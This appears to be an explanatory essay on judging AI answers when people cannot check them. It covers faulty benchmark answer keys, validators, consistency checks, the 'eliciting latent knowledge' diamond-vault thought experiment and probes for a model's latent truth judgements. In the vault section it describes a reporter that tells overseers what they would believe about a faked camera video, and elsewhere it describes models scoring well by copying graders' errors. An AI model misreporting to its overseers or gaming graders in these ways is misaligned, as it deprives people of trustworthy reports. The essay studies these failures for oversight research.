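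Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. A model that is always right scores 90%, while one that makes exactly the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key scores 100%. The key can also put less extreme models in the wrong order:

| Model | Marked right where the key is right | Marked right where the key is wrong | Score | Truly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
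| Always right | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 100% |
| Shares all the key's errors | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Right on 95% of each group | 855 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 85.5% | 95% |
| Shares 80 of the key's errors and makes 90 others | 810 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 89% | 83% |

The third model is right much more often than the fourth but gets a lower score. A model can learn the experts' mistakes from textbooks the experts also used or from a leaked copy of the test.

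Strong models now expose errors in answer keys that specialists wrote carefully. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 right. The team initially counted several more errors, but when the experts re-examined those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and all of Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. The one problem it failed was to find the equation behind a given curve, and the team concedes that the solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

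If experts correct an answer key by rechecking only the answers on which a model disagrees with it, the model's score can only rise, because errors that the model and the key share stay hidden. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent failures on six physics benchmarks and decide whether the model, the question and its answer key, or the grading program was at fault. In one case the program gave no credit for a model's answer that the tension in a rope was P/(3√6), although this equals the key's √6P/18. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises, the physicists attributed only four of 152 apparent failures to the model.

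One of the benchmarks was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of very hard questions written by experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the original 202 questions and 78.7% on the 116 that remained after the audit. But the physicists had audited only questions that this model failed on every attempt in an earlier run. If it also failed all 86 removed questions in the scored run, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The higher score is therefore more accurate only if those questions really were flawed. The physicists could see the model's answers while judging the questions, so a persuasive wrong answer may have swayed some of them.

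The evidence from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, is less open to this objection. The official solutions were unavailable, so the physicists derived their own for 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone changed a question. Even if it had failed all of the other 14, it would have scored about 66% overall, roughly twice the 32.3% that an independent testing firm reported.

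Careful review cannot repair every question. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 as written, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689, in some cases because specialists disagreed or the answer depended on unusual assumptions. Those 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, had an answer in the key but no established correct answer.

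A vote among models is a poor substitute for expert review. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for errors in cybersecurity tests by flagging questions where at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the answer key. An automated check of about 1,000 flagged questions found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Models learn from much of the same text, so they often make the same mistakes.

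### Hard to find but easy to check

Some answers need no answer key because anyone can check them. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

Mathematicians can check proofs in a similar way with Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to verify. No matter who wrote a proof, a small program accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A grader can therefore mark a proof correct even if they could never have found it themselves.

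One recent example is the "dying percolation conjecture", which Chandra and colleagues list among the important open problems that AI agents have solved, citing a guide to the proof in Lean. The conjecture concerns an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is open with the same probability. Below a critical probability, the open links form only finite clusters, while above it an infinite cluster appears. The proof shows that no infinite cluster exists exactly at the critical probability in two or more dimensions.

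People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean will accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that anyone understands why. Chandra and colleagues mention that some people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise. A teaching test like the one for grandmasters could show whether studying such a proof helps mathematicians prove other theorems.

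Physics answers can only partly be checked this way. The answers in *TheoPhysEval* are numbers that are very hard to guess, so a match is good evidence that the calculation is right. But *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of derivations in theoretical physics, points out that a matching number does not establish that the derivation is valid. A model may reach the right number by a method that fails in other cases. A proof checker also cannot establish that a theory's assumptions are true of the physical world.

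For many other questions, a check becomes possible only when the future arrives, as with unpublished experiments, and for some it never does.

### A benchmark of unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark without an answer key. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They kept those that were at least two years old, had enough views and votes, and had no answers at all, which left 33,916. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague, easy or subjective, leaving 7,685, and people chose the final 500. The topics range from mathematics to identifying a science-fiction book from a partial description of its plot.

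Someone may know the answer to a question that is unanswered on Stack Exchange. If the question asks for the title of a science-fiction book, for example, the book's author knows it and the person who asked would probably recognise it. The answers to such questions are hard to find but easy to check, whereas a specialist may need days to check an answer to a mathematics question.

To reduce the work for specialists, Nie's team built *validators*, which use language models to rule out wrong answers. The standard version has three stages:

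1. A model infers what question the answer would be answering and compares it with the real one. This catches answers that miss the point.
2. It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

At each stage the model gives several verdicts, and a single rejection is enough to fail the answer.

Testing a validator requires known answers, so the team used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and hid the key. The published percentages imply that the answers to 65 of these questions were right:

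| Method | Answers passed | Right answers among them | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simply asked | 445 | 59 | 21.6% |
| o3, simply asked | about 246 | 51 | 58% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each using all three stages | 40 | 16 | 85.4% |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | 87% |

The best validator gave fewer correct verdicts than a rule that rejects every answer. It is still more useful than that rule, because 40% of the answers it passed were correct, compared with 13% of all answers. However, it rejected 49 of the 65 correct answers. The team scored the validators against the exam's original key, which later audits found to be faulty, so some answers counted as wrongly passed may have been correct.

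Simple validators overrated answers from their own model and from other models by the same developer. The choice of validator also changed which model came first, so Nie and colleagues advise against using validators alone to rank models. They leave the final decision to people.

On the unsolved questions, 144 answers passed the validator. People had checked 91 of these by publication, and ten (11%) were right, well below the 31–40% that the strongest validators achieved on the exam. Many of the wrong answers cited works that do not exist. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably solve many more of the questions. But someone would still have to judge the answers that pass, and there may be nobody able to do that for the hardest questions.

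### Catching a model in a contradiction

An evaluator who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers conflict. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed tests based on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Each test uses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. If a model's answers break the relation, at least one must be wrong.

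For example, an event A either happens or does not, so

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and, when asked separately, a 70% chance that they will hold half or fewer. The two probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 130%. Whatever the right probability is, the two errors must add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 15 points or more. Someone could also profit from the contradiction by selling the model two tickets at the prices its forecasts imply. If the model paid 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if women hold over half the seats, and 70 cents for one worth $1 if they don't, the seller would collect $1.30 and pay out $1 in either case.

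Fluri's team tried this on 175 pairs of real forecasting questions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of pairs with GPT-4 and for 52.6% with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did worse on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), and strongly violated it in 58.8% of cases. When the team instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but performance on Bayes' rule and on reworded questions did not improve. Training a model to pass one check may therefore make it look more reliable without making its forecasts more coherent in general.

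Chess provides a test on a program that is already far better than people. Fluri's team used Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The team made changes that should not affect the rating and recorded how often it moved:

| Change | Positions | Moved by more than 0.05 | Moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
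| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but sometimes serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black that let White force checkmate. Its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% once Black played the move. A novice could notice that something was wrong without knowing the right move. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only three to seven. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

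Passing these tests is much weaker evidence of correctness than failing them is of error. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would satisfy both probability rules. Even confident answers can be consistent and wrong. For 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions and their opposites, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer without contradiction, and only one of them gets every answer right.

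Consistency checks are more informative when one of the linked questions has a known answer. If a model's claim about an unknown fact implies a result that a laboratory can measure, and the measurement contradicts that result, the claim is wrong. When none of the linked answers can be checked, a contradiction shows that at least one is wrong but not which one.

### The diamond in the vault

A different approach is to make a model report what it has already worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault to explain why this is difficult. The AI's predictor takes a camera's view and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions that lead to videos people like.

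People will like a video that shows the diamond on its pedestal, but the camera could show this either because the diamond is safe or because a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera. In the second case, the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so some of its internal numbers must reflect the theft even though its output shows only a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on situations they understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

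| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that says what is true | Reporter that says what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training includes only cases like the first two, it doesn't favour the truthful reporter. If cases like the third were added, the people labelling them would see a diamond and answer "yes", so training would penalise the truthful reporter and reward the other one. In the same way, a model that copies the graders' mistakes gets full marks when the answer key contains those mistakes.

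Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable system could fool those too. They think training on easy cases might produce an honest reporter, since the predictor already has the relevant information and translating it into words may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure.

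Christiano and colleagues build such cases by supposing that the predictor and the people each use a network of linked variables, and that the two networks differ. A truthful reporter must translate the predictor's variables into human ones. If the translation is complicated, the training may instead produce a reporter that works out what people would conclude from the video. They call the translation problem *ontology identification*.

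The vault is easier in one respect than an unstated regularity, because people at least know what question to ask.

### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find a model's judgement of truth without human answers. Its method, *contrast-consistent search*, combines a probe with the rule that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true.

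The researchers make two copies of a yes-or-no question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the model's internal representation of each. From every "Yes" copy they subtract the average of all the "Yes" copies, and they do the same for "No". This makes it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe then turns each copy into a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training adjusts it to minimise the average of

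[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is the contradiction that Fluri's team measured, squared. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Four pairs of values show how the loss works:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

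Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also remained accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

The first two rows of the table have the same loss, so a probe that swaps true and false on every question has as low a loss as one that gets them right. In tests, researchers usually resolve this by using the answer key to choose whichever direction scores higher. One or two known answers would be enough to choose the direction for an accurate probe, but for a poor one the choice inflates the score, for example from 47% to 53%.

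In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raised a deeper objection, that the loss does not single out truth. A probe could give the "Yes" copy of a question 1 and the "No" copy 0 if the question mentions a city, and the reverse if it doesn't. This probe would never contradict itself and would always be confident, so its loss would be exactly 0, even though it ignores whether "yes" is the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss in this way using any yes-or-no property of the questions.

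In practice, the property the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the model's internal representation. When Farquhar's team added a character's opinion to the prompts, the probe could learn that opinion instead of the right answer. The probe could also learn what people believe, which satisfies the loss as well as the truth does, so contrast-consistent search cannot guarantee a truthful reporter for the vault.

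### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to answer this objection by demanding more than consistency. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, has a model label a large set of examples as true or false and looks for labels that fit together. It gives each set of labels the score

α × Σ log P(label *i* | example *i* and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

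P is the probability the model gives to one label given the others, and α sets how much these probabilities count relative to contradictions. Suppose four labels follow a pattern the model recognises, so it gives each a probability of 0.9. Their natural logarithms sum to −0.42. If the labels follow no such pattern and each gets 0.4, the sum is −3.67. With α at 50, the scores are about −21 and −183.

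There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search begins with about eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that improves the score and, mostly at the start, some that do not.

The team then trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels supplied by people or by the benchmark:

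| Task | Coherence method | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The blog posts are the most relevant case because people are bad at the task. Five human judges identified the blogger's gender correctly about 60% of the time, as checked against the gender each blogger had stated. A method that reported what readers believe would also have scored about 60%. The model used differences that people mostly miss, as in predicting sex from retinal photographs. However, the blogs were public, and Wen and colleagues cannot inspect the training data of the Llama models they used, so memorised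 posts may have contributed to the result.

The test on misconceptions also suggests that the method does more than repeat popular belief. But people have published corrections to most common misconceptions, so a model could do well by following what well-informed people write, which would not help on questions that experts also get wrong.

Wen's team also designed a task to make the method fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was the one that mentioned the sun. The model's only instruction was to choose the better poem, and the method did no better than guessing. The method can elicit a concept only if the concept is already prominent in the model and relevant to the task. The blog task met this condition because the difference between male and female authors is familiar, even if the cues are not. The method may also fail on a regularity that corresponds to no familiar category.

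*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both results. It argues that such methods succeed when the original model already approximates the process that produced the data well. On this account, pretraining supplies the knowledge, and the search for coherence only brings it out. If a model has absorbed a mistake found in most of the literature, the most coherent labels may well contain it too.

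### When the most prominent pattern is not the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. In the usual benchmarks, truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false ones are equally common, and every question has an answer. The team built tests without these advantages and tried a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models, including contrast-consistent search and a method related to Wen's that uses less compute and was similarly accurate in earlier work.

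In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, which lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Another test applied the methods to political statements to determine whether they were factually correct. Nearly all the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

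Rare events were also hard to detect. The team tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe, as most real collections would be. Without labels, no method had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. Every method was about equally confident in both, so no one could have told from its confidence that half the questions were unanswerable. Combining several methods helped in some cases but solved none of the three problems reliably.

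These experiments used models that are small by current standards and did not let them reason in writing, so newer models may do better. Canavan and colleagues worry more about failures that nobody notices. A method that labelled political leaning instead of truth, for example, would still produce confident, consistent answers. The researchers could measure such failures because they had the correct answers, but people would use these methods mainly where the correct answers are unknown.

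Before relying on a method, researchers could test it on questions that people usually get wrong but whose correct answers are on record, and withhold those answers from the method. The blog posts are one such set, and retinal photographs could be another for models that accept images. If the method's answers matched the human judges' answers and not the record, it would be acting like the reporter that outputs what a person would believe.
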